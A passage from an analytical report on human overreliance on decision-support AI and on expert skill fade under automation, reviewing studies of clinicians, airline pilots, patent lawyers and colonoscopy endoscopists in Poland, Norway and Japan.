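| Ranked list of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. With step-by-step reasoning, participants agreed with the model more often when it was right and about as often when it was wrong, so the format seems to have reduced undertrust more than overtrust. Part of its advantage came from the model's accuracy, which was 80% with step-by-step reasoning and 75% without it. In cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant benefit. It was also about 126 words longer than the short output, which adds roughly half a minute of reading.

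The ranked list's failure is surprising because doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth.

Citations can also mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw a model's answer with its sources and judged whether the sources supported it. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

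When doctors had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time if they did not. When doctors had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported the model's answer, compared with 23 of 25 if they did not. The doctors were right to take support seriously, because the model was correct on 93% of the questions where most raters saw support and on 66% of the others. But a source can support a wrong answer, such as when it describes a different kind of patient.

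The experiment does not prove that the citations changed the doctors' minds. Every doctor saw citations, and those who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

Experience probably helps people use explanations well. Columbia DBMI reports that a language model's explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, while primary care physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did.

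### Giving less direct advice

Some designers try to prevent overtrust by leaving more of the choice to the user. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues tested this on 228 US critical care physicians in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), using six hard cases in which the AI's advice was often poor. Each physician saw either one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. A panel of five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment.

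Physicians chose an optimal treatment 56% of the time when the AI showed them one recommendation, 48% when it showed options to consider, 43% when it showed options to avoid, and 47% without AI. Only the difference between showing one recommendation and showing options to avoid was statistically clear. If physicians had always followed the single recommendation, they would have been right just 32% of the time.

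The physicians did better than the advice by adjusting it. The treatments formed a grid, with the amount of fluid on one axis and drugs that raise blood pressure on the other. When the recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a neighbouring square, which was usually a much better treatment than one further away. But they also moved towards the exact recommendation about as much when it was poor as when it was good, so some overtrust remained.

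A single clear recommendation may have let the physicians focus more on the patient. Several who saw multiple options complained that the suggestions conflicted, and many who were told which options to avoid wanted to know what to do instead. The median decision took 106 seconds, which is long enough to adjust a plan but longer than a Patriot crew has.

### Training with real failures

Lectures about AI errors do not seem to be enough, since doctors in the trial who had 20 hours of AI training still did worse with flawed advice. Seeing a system fail may work better. In a 2008 laboratory experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with a diagnostic aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely.

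Such training can cause undertrust. Li and colleagues repeated their photo experiment with 126 new participants, who practised with immediate feedback and learned whether the AI's confidence was too high or too low. This time, 74% recognised an overconfident AI, up from 26%, and participants followed less of its wrong advice. But they also trusted its predictions less and rejected more of its correct advice, so their final accuracy was no better.

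How often the system fails in training probably matters. If it errs in 1 of 100 cases at work but in half of the cases in the simulator, trainees may learn to distrust it in general. A trainer can reduce this risk by telling them the real error rate and pairing each failure with a similar case that the system gets right. In the icing example, that means teaching pilots which kinds of ice the software misreads. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations that give clinicians deliberately wrong advice, but it does not test them.

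This training takes staff away from work for some hours but doesn't slow down each decision, so it is one of the few remedies that suit emergencies.

### Second readers and assigned challengers

A second expert can catch errors that the first accepts, but the result depends heavily on the rule for settling disagreements. Suppose two experts like the one in the aircraft example independently judge the 200 disputed cases, and each adopts 70% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice.

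- If either can veto the advice, the pair adopts only 49% of the right advice and 25% of the wrong advice. The score falls from 868 to about 854.
- If one acceptance is enough, the pair adopts 91% of the right advice and 75% of the wrong advice. The score rises to about 882.

A veto therefore reduces overtrust but also lowers accuracy. It makes sense when acting on wrong advice is much worse than ignoring right advice, as in a decision to fire. Real pairs of experts gain less than these figures because they share training and tend to make the same mistakes. They gain very little if the second expert has seen the first one's answer.

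Having a second reader for every case roughly doubles the work, so it helps to choose which cases get one. The Swedish breast screening trial used AI scores to decide which scans needed two radiologists. Sánchez reports that with this approach, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were found between screening rounds, compared with 1.76 under the usual double reading. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that the approach did not reduce work by missing more cancers.

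An assigned challenger argues against the system's advice, whatever she privately thinks of it. The role makes it easier to object, and the Gettysburg's crew objected too little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* also lists second opinions and deliberation among the methods with positive results, but that is only indirect evidence for an assigned challenger. A challenger who objects every time may be easy to ignore. She should also challenge the team when it is about to reject the system's advice.

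### When there is no time

Professional pilots interviewed for *Resilience Through Appropriation* did not want to deliberately assess a system's trustworthiness in the middle of an emergency, though they would not trust it blindly either. The interviews were about software that helps pilots choose another airport when they cannot land as planned. In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, which used similar prototypes, pilots wanted a guarantee that the system was trustworthy. They seemed to prefer subtle hints about relevant data to a ranked list of airports.

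These are opinions about mock-ups, and no designer can guarantee that advice will always be right. But an earlier icing study by Sarter gives some support for the preference. Wrong information made pilots perform worse than they did with no aid, especially when the display told them what to do instead of showing the state of the aircraft. The harm was also greater in unfamiliar icing conditions.

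In an emergency, a confidence figure is useful only if people can see it at once. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* compared two map displays, one that printed the probability beside each target and one that showed it only when users moved the pointer over a dot. Users understood the situation better with the printed probabilities. The sample was small, but the result is plausible.

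### Pressure to accept advice

An organisation can undo all of these remedies by making agreement easier than disagreement. *SimClinician* (2025), a simulation for testing how psychologists work with AI, lets them accept its assessment with one click but prompts them for a short statement if they override it, to discourage impulsive changes. In a busy clinic, though, a doctor who overrode the system 20 times a day and spent a minute on each statement could save 20 minutes by agreeing instead.

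Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for disregarding a right one. The body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. One suggestion is for doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a system's advice, giving a reason other than that the system produced it. A hospital could ask for this on a random sample of both kinds of decision, so that accepting advice takes as much effort as rejecting it. It should also set daily case targets that leave doctors time to disagree with the system.

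### Choosing a remedy

The time available rules out many of the options.

| Time available | What to use | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | A calibrated figure beside the advice, rules agreed in advance for when to ignore the system, and earlier practice with its real failures | Pop-up checks, long explanations and figures hidden behind a click |
| Minutes | The expert's own answer first, unless the system is clearly more accurate, then one recommendation with reasoning she can check, and a second reader for disputed or low-confidence cases | Long lists of options, and a second reader who has seen the first answer |
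| Review afterwards | Independent readings of a random sample, including cases where expert and system agreed, and a check of the confidence figures against outcomes | Reviewing only overrides or accidents |

One job may need all three rows. An officer with an incoming track on the screen has time only for the first. At a change of watch, the outgoing crew has several minutes to tell the new crew which identification equipment has been failing and what a missing reply now means. Afterwards, reviewers can replay the recorded tracks to find out how often the system's labels were right, a figure worth showing on the next crew's screen.

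## Which skills fade when automation does the work

The remedies for overtrust assume that an expert can still judge a case without the system. After years of using it, her ability to do so depends on which parts of the job she has stopped doing and how fast unused skills fade.

### Forgetting without practice

Most research on skill fade tests people who have learned a task and then stopped doing it completely. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 results of this kind. People lost almost nothing in the first day. After more than a year without practice, scores had dropped by 1.4 standard deviations, so the average person did worse than about 92% of people do straight after training. The article says people performed "at less than 92%" of their earlier level, which suggests a far smaller loss and appears to be a mistake.

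Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones, by an average of 1.15 versus 0.75 standard deviations. Losses were also about three times as large when researchers measured accuracy (1.00) as when they measured speed (0.32). *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), an analysis of 1,344 results, also found that accuracy fades faster than speed in skills that involve movement. Without practice, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. Someone who returns to a task after a long break may therefore work at close to the old pace but make more mistakes, which a supervisor who watches only the pace will miss.

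It is hard to say how far these rates apply to experts. In Arthur and colleagues' analysis, 88% of the results came from laboratories, where people had usually learned the task only recently. Practice beyond the point of getting a task right, which psychologists call overlearning, should slow the loss. A trainee who needs ten attempts to get a task right and then makes five more has overlearned it by 50%. A fire commander with 23 years' experience has practised far more than that. Earlier reviewers thought overlearning gave strong protection. Arthur and colleagues found that it made little difference, but only 30 of their results included information about it, and those covered a narrow range of overlearning.

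How skill loss progresses over time is also uncertain. *Procedural skill retention and decay* estimates that accuracy drops by 0.08 standard deviations a month. At that rate, the accountants would have lost nearly seven standard deviations over the seven years they relied on their software. That is more than people have to lose, so the decline must level off. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, a dissertation on almost the same set of studies, estimates that the gains from initial training are gone after one to two and a half years. But *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which covers training relevant to workplaces, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear link with time. A figure such as 6.5 months is an average over very different tasks, so it can't show when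 a particular skill will be lost.

Most experts who use a decision-support system still do some parts of the job themselves and leave others to the system. Studies of people who stopped using a skill entirely cannot show what happens to these experts' skill at each part.

### What airline pilots kept and lost

Airline pilots are a good group to study because they fly often but leave much of the flying to automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 of them for about five hours in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, about three-quarters of it in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows a programmed route and shows the aircraft's position on a map.

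The researchers had the pilots fly some simulator runs without the autopilot, which moves the controls. In other runs the pilots also lost the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. In a separate condition they navigated without the flight management computer and its map. Most had never flown to the airport used in the simulation. The copilot carried out their requests but gave no advice.

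The pilots' hand flying was mostly intact. All 16 had trained thoroughly in flying without the autopilot or flight director, although only two still practised it even sometimes. When they flew the arrival at the airport with neither aid, they went off course once in 48 chances, compared with never on autopilot. They strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned height five times, versus once on autopilot, and more than 10 knots from the assigned speed seven times, versus four. These differences could be due to chance. During the missed approach, the busiest phase, in which the pilot abandons a landing and climbs away, they missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

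Navigation went much worse. Without the computer, the pilots had to use radio beacons and a paper chart, and only one of the 16 got through without a significant error. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so they still knew how to work the equipment. What they lost track of was where they were in the procedure:

- Four did not descend to an altitude that they had read aloud from the chart.
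- Four did not set the final course printed on the chart, and they passed at least two nautical miles to one side of the point where they should have abandoned the landing.
- Three went below the minimum height for the approach.
- Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

Steve Casner told Inside Science that pilots flying without automation have to build and keep updating a picture of where they are, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

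In the last part of the experiment, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then introduced three faults. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lags | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned height |
| Pilot's heading indicator is wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
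| All airspeed readings are wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

During the first two faults, other cockpit instruments gave correct readings. All five pilots who did not check the other altimeters went to the wrong height. When the airspeed readings failed, 14 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning but only five added power. Half the pilots set off the warning between four and 13 times. Pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar faults.

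Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, with no earlier scores and no comparison group of pilots who had flown with less automation, so these results do not prove that automation erodes thinking skills, although they are often cited as proof. Fade is still the most likely explanation for the navigation errors, because every pilot had trained with beacons and none still practised with them. It is less certain for the instrument faults, because three of the 16 pilots did not report having had much training in such problems.

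The tasks also differed in difficulty. A pilot can see on the instruments that he has drifted off a heading, but a basic panel doesn't show that he has forgotten to descend. This difference in feedback may explain part of the gap between hand flying and navigation. But in 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported a similar split in an experiment with people who had trained in instrument flying and then stopped for four months. The trainees kept most of their control skills, while their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly.

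Attention may partly explain why some pilots lost more skill than others. About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, 20% of their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) but no more errors in hand flying. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow along mentally while the computer navigates. This is plausible, but with 16 pilots the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The pilots whose minds wandered may also have made errors because they were not concentrating that day, rather than because they had lost skill.

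The study found no significant link between recent practice and the quality of hand flying, but only two of its pilots ever practised without the flight director, so it had little chance of detecting one. A 2010 study by Ebbatson and three co-workers examined this link directly in airline pilots. Casner and colleagues cite it as finding, as they did, that pilots were rusty but made few serious errors.

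### Accountants and patent lawyers

Like the pilots, the accountants at the firm could still operate their tools but no longer knew about a step that the software had always done for them.

An experiment on patent lawyers by the economist David Autor and six Google researchers provides a stronger test because it had a control group. According to Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, 133 lawyers at 11 US firms took part and 91 completed it. Under the plan registered in advance, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), about two-thirds of the lawyers, chosen at random, received an AI tool for three months, both for the test tasks and for their daily work. The lawyers drafted parts of a patent at the start and again three months later, and raters who did not know who had used AI scored the drafts.

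Lawyers with the AI tool wrote better drafts than the control group, by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days and 0.38 after 90 days. Both groups then reviewed a patent application without AI. According to the newsletter The Signal, the lawyers who had used the tool for three months did 0.32 standard deviations better on average than the control group, when they should have done worse if the tool had weakened their judgement. Senior lawyers did 0.45 better, while those with less than seven years' experience showed no average gain.

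This is good evidence that experienced lawyers do not quickly lose their judgement when they use AI, but much weaker evidence against slow losses. At 0.08 standard deviations a month, even complete disuse would lower skill by only 0.24 standard deviations in three months, and an experiment with 91 people could easily fail to detect a loss of that size. Nearly a third of the lawyers did not finish, and the result would look too favourable if those who struggled without the tool were more likely to leave. Google paid for the experiment, and the participating firms draft patents for Google.

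The tool may not have displaced much practice either. La Gaceta's *La IA puede acelerar el trabajo jurídico* reports that in the first round it saved the lawyers about ten minutes on a task that took 112, by their own estimates, and that after 90 days the saving was no longer statistically clear, so the lawyers were presumably still doing most of the thinking. People who draft with AI also have to check what it writes, so the AI group may have had more practice at reviewing than the control group. The unaided test measured reviewing, so the reported results do not show whether these lawyers could still write a patent from scratch as well as before.

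### Learning a skill with the system present

Many of the junior lawyers were still acquiring the judgement that the test measured, so their result is about learning. Yao (2026) notes in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that juniors who had used AI scored either well or badly more often than the control group did. The tool may have helped some of them learn faster, while others may have let it do the work they would have learned from.

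Several experiments with students and other learners support this reading. Yao describes one by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI did worse on average in a quiz afterwards. In that group, those who asked for explanations still learned the library, while those who had the AI write or debug the code scored far lower. However, the developers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more able or more interested to begin with.

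Yao also describes a high school mathematics experiment in which researchers controlled the kind of help students received. Access to a standard chatbot raised students' practice grades by 48% but lowered their grades on exams without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints raised practice grades without lowering exam grades. This is better evidence that the harm comes from receiving answers rather than from AI itself.

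Using AI for one task can also improve people's work on the next, even when they do that one without AI. National Law Review's *Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking* describes an experiment in which law students summarised legal sources, some of them with AI, and then all applied the sources to a client's problem without it. The students who had used AI did better on the second task, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The researchers think the better summaries gave these students a better start. This is a real benefit, but it does not mean the students had become better at legal reasoning, and one short exercise cannot show the effect of years of use.

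Yao's own data cover a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025, and 10,419 people who practised on a competitive programming website. Yao could not see who used AI, so he or she looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among users with no connection to the major contests that ban AI, those with stronger signs of AI use gained about 18 fewer rating points, a shortfall equal to 6% of the average gain. Among users who had qualified for those contests, signs of AI use had no clear link to rating gains. The difference between the groups is only just statistically significant, and Yao calculates that it could shrink almost to zero depending on which users stopped practising.

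This is weak evidence about skill fade in experts, because most of the participants were still learning. The experiments do suggest a mechanism that could also affect experts, since the outcome of each seems to depend on how much of the thinking people still do. But experts start with years of practice, so leaving the thinking to automation might take much longer to weaken their skills.

### Whether cues fade before actions

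In a recognition-primed decision, an expert chooses an action based on the cues she notices. Decision-support systems often search for the cues and leave the action to the person. If people lose the parts of a skill that they stop practising, an expert who uses such a system should lose the habit of looking for cues before she loses the ability to act on them. A fire captain who had relied on a thermal camera for ten years could still get his crew out of a house quickly, but he might no longer notice that a room was unusually quiet for how hot it was.

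The studies of pilots and lawyers were not designed to test this prediction, but some of their results bear on it. The pilots who failed to descend had read out the correct altitude and could surely fly a descent, but they missed the moment to start it, which the computer normally detects. The flight director may have a similar effect, because a pilot who hand-flies by following its commands practices moving the controls but has less need to read the instruments. Casner and colleagues think this practice is probably not enough to keep instrument scanning sharp.

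The instrument faults fit the prediction less well. Across the three faults, pilots noticed a problem in 47 of 48 cases, even though a warning system normally does this for them. They looked at other instruments in only 36. So they recognised an odd reading but often did not look for the cue that would explain it. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots diagnosed the fault, but few added power at the first stall warning.

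This suggests a narrower prediction, that experts are most likely to lose the ability to pick up cues they have to seek out and to keep their skill at actions they still perform regularly. Their skill at actions needed only in rare emergencies may fade as fast as their ability to pick up any cue.

Two other findings don't show whether people lose the ability to notice problems unprompted. Arthur and colleagues found slightly less loss in tests of recognition (0.85 standard deviations) than in tests of recall (0.96). But recognition tests ask people to pick out something they have learned when it is put in front of them, which is very different from noticing unprompted that a fire sounds wrong. The patent lawyers did have to search for flaws, and they did no worse after using AI, but they had never stopped reviewing patents. Studies of doctors who look for polyps with and without software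 come closer to a fair test.

A direct test would score experts separately on noticing cues and choosing actions. The tester shows them recorded cases without the system's output and asks what they notice. She then tells them about any cues they missed and asks what they would do. If the skill of noticing cues fades first, scores for noticing will fall from year to year while scores for choosing actions stay the same. Such experts would need practice in searching for cues, and drills in emergency procedures would help them little.

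### Reasons to expect little loss

Most professionals who use these systems still do much of the job themselves. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off to maintain their skills. Even occasional practice may help, since *Procedural skill retention and decay* identifies occasional chances to perform a task as a possible influence on how fast people lose the skill.

Earlier tools also did less harm than people feared. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also cite an analysis of more than 400,000 older adults that linked the use of technology to a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Neither result comes from experts at work, and healthier people may be more likely to use technology. But similar evidence links habitual GPS use to a steeper decline in spatial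 memory over three years.

A result from real work is more persuasive. Yao describes a study of a call centre whose AI assistant sometimes broke down. During these failures, workers who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. The assistant had helped novices and less skilled workers most, so these workers had probably learned from it. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether experts keep what they already know.

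Continued practice protects skills only if people practise what they will need when the system fails. The pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, but none of them regularly navigated by beacons. The accountants' daily work also did not include the step they later missed. To judge how much protection continued work gives, an organisation has to list the tasks its staff would take over in a breakdown and check when they last did each one.

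Asking people whether skills have declined is much less useful than testing them. Legal Cheek's *Research suggests AI is impacting junior lawyers’ judgement* (2026) reports a survey of nearly 900 UK lawyers, of whom 72% named deep legal reasoning and argument as the biggest skills gap among juniors. Only 2% thought AI strengthens learning. But the survey did not test any juniors, and lawyers might have named the same gap before AI existed. The law students who did better after using AI are another reason to be cautious about such opinions.

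People can also misjudge their own performance. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, let students and staff at a German university use ChatGPT to solve mathematical problems. On the hardest problem, 48% of the answers were right, but participants' confidence in their answers was about 35 percentage points higher. The final round had only 23 participants and the study had no control group, so it does not show whether AI reduced their skill.

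Self-reports can therefore miss a real loss of skill as easily as they can indicate one that hasn't happened. If the accounting firm's managers had surveyed the department a year before they retired the software, the staff would probably have said they were confident in their skills.

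## Testing for skill fade: the colonoscopy studies

Many doctors who perform colonoscopies now use software that does part of the searching and leaves the rest of the job to them. If the ability to seek out cues is the first skill experts lose, these doctors should be among the first to show it. Their hospitals also routinely record what they find, so researchers can measure how well they perform on real patients without the software.

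### The task and its measure

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then draws it back slowly while inspecting the lining on a screen. The endoscopist removes growths called polyps during the examination and sends them to a pathologist, who identifies which are adenomas, which can turn into cancer.

A single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas, according to *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025). Some never come into the camera's view, and others appear on the screen but the doctor doesn't recognise them. Detection software helps only with the second problem, by drawing a box around anything suspicious as it appears.

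The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate also depends heavily on who the patients are. In the Polish study described below, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. If the share of older patients fell by ten percentage points, the detection rate would drop by about two points even if the doctors' skill stayed the same.

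Doctors usually find more adenomas while the software is on. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the adenoma detection rate was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it. The American Gastroenterological Association still made no recommendation for or against using it, because nobody knew whether finding the extra adenomas affected cancer rates or deaths. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* lists ACCEPT, a large trial still running in early 2026, among the studies that could answer this question.

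Evidence from US health records is encouraging but weak. *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026) reports that cancers appearing between examinations were nearly half as common in the AI era as before. The researchers compared 2015–2019 with 2022–2025, according to *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* (HMP Global Learning Network). Much else changed between those periods, including the recommended age for starting screening. The comparison also doesn't show how well doctors perform when the software is off.

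### A fall in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that were taking part in ACCEPT. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The centres installed detection software in late 2021. It then switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

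The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the centres introduced the software with unaided examinations from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, when the doctors were still getting used to it. The doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

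After adjusting for patients' age, sex and symptoms and for differences between doctors, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89). This means the odds, which are the number of examinations that found something divided by the number that did not, fell by about 31%.

The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before. They found six cancers before the change and eight after. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* calls this reassuring and explains that cancers and large polyps are easier to see. This explanation is plausible, but 14 cancers are far too few to show whether doctors had begun to miss any.

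The fall in the detection rate varied widely between centres and between doctors. Calculated from the study's counts, the rate fell by about 12 and 8 percentage points at the two centres that had started highest, and by about 4 and 1 at the other two. It fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women among the doctors, and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men. The five women accounted for about two-thirds of the missing detections.

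UCSF CODEX concludes that the best performers declined the most. Budzyń and colleagues are more cautious, because a centre that scores unusually high in one period will tend to score lower in the next by chance. This regression to the mean could explain why the best centres' scores fell the most. It is a weaker explanation for the overall fall, since the researchers did not choose the four centres for their high scores.

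### What else changed in those months

The published criticisms mostly concern other changes that happened at the same time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient.

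Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They accept that this may have distorted the result, through the workload or by bringing in patients with fewer adenomas to find.

The recorded differences between the patients do not seem large enough to explain the fall. The later group had more men, who have more adenomas, but it was younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. For age alone to lower the rate by six points, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have to fall by about 29 points, far more than a three-year shift in the median suggests. Unrecorded differences are harder to rule out. The reason for the examination was missing in more than a third of cases, and Zhou thinks some confounding probably remains.

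Zhou also notes that the study has no figures for withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel on the way out. Doctors would probably find less in seven minutes than in nine, so withdrawal times could have helped show whether they were hurrying or were looking just as long and seeing less. Zhou adds that the doctors' overall rate of 25.7% was below the US target of 35%, so the result may not apply to American doctors.

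In the same three months, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, which is also below their rate of 28.4% before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors' own performance had dropped and that the software made up part of the loss. They add that the same drop may have occurred among doctors in the comparison groups of the randomised trials, which would make the software look better than it is. Zhou replies that nobody can judge this without checking whether those doctors had already been exposed to AI.

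Busier lists and different patients could explain the results just as well as a loss of skill. If they had lowered the unaided rate to 22.4%, software that raises the detection rate by a fifth, as this product did in an earlier trial, would bring it to about 27%. That is close to the 25.3% the doctors achieved with it. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have needed similar doctors who had no software during the same months.

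Even if the software caused the fall, it may not have done so through skill fade. Osmani doubts that doctors with such long experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they had changed their habits instead. An experiment that several of the researchers cite found that doctors moved their eyes less across the image when the software was on. If they kept that habit on days without the software, they would miss adenomas they still knew how to recognise.

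van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a more favourable reading. They think doctors may shift their attention from spotting polyps to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining. This becomes unsafe, in their view, only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the software is missing or wrong.

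In a letter printed beside the one from van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov raise the opposite worry, that the study may have missed part of the loss. The study's detection rate leaves out sessile serrated lesions, growths that can also lead to cancer and that detection software has not helped doctors find. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors agree that the effect could be larger for these lesions. They describe their study as a source of hypotheses and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is real. Sánchez likewise describes the result as a signal from a single before-and-after study.

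### No lasting change in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without detection software, then with it, and then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other seven were less experienced.

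The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, because this needs no report from a pathologist.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

None of the changes for the experienced doctors was statistically clear. The less experienced doctors found more with the software on. Over half of that gain remained in the group's rate afterwards, but mostly because three of the doctors with the lowest rates did only 56 examinations between them in the last phase. If every doctor had repeated their first-phase rate, the group's rate in the last phase would have been 35.8%, close to the actual 36.3%. Pedersen and colleagues' own model, which allows for differences between doctors, gives an odds ratio of 1.03, or practically no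 change.

The result for experienced doctors is some evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the software did not help these doctors, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it. If they largely ignored its boxes and searched as they always had, they lost no practice, and we would not expect their skill to fade. Second, the patients changed. In the last phase, experienced doctors saw fewer people returning for checks after earlier polyps, who are about twice as likely as patients with symptoms to have a polyp of this size. Overall, the change in the reasons for examination would lower the rate by roughly half a point, so it could account for about half of the drop from 28.3% to 27.2%.

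### Three years in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre put detection software in half its examination rooms, and the doctors worked in both kinds of room throughout. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it.

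The researchers tracked performance with a running score that rises when a doctor does better than a set standard and falls when the doctor does worse. In the rooms without software, doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25% before the software was introduced improved over the three years, while those who had started below 25% stayed about the same. Regression to the mean should have lowered the better group's rates, which makes their improvement more impressive. But the study had no group of doctors who never used the software, and such doctors might have improved just as much.

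*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the study, treats the result as reassuring but notes that some of the researchers had helped develop the software. The editorial also contrasts the result with a fall in Poland "especially among less experienced endoscopists". This is wrong, because all 19 Polish doctors were experienced.

Henry and East (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that doctors in the Japanese data found more invasive cancers, and more adenomas with severe abnormalities, without the software than with it. Henry and East suggest that the software may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

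The comparison is weaker than the published percentages suggest. The Japanese researchers' *Reply to Henry and East* gives the rates of severely abnormal adenomas as 4.6% without the software and 3.0% with it, but the counts as 79 and 72. With 2,356 patients in each group, those counts come to 3.4% and 3.1%. The published percentages therefore appear to be shares of all the growths found. Doctors using the software found more small growths, which made the severely abnormal ones a smaller share of the total.

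The gap in cancers is larger, at 31 without the software and 16 with it, and is harder to explain by chance. But the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, and a doctor would be unlikely to overlook one that size because of a box drawn elsewhere. The researchers think it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in a way the matching did not account for.

### Doctors who trained with the software

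Trainees have less skill to lose than experts, but they might never learn to search for lesions on their own. Orzeszko and colleagues compared three Polish doctors trained with detection software with three trained without it. Each then did 1,000 examinations unaided. The doctors trained with the software found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, and also found more sessile serrated lesions (12.5% against 7.1%).

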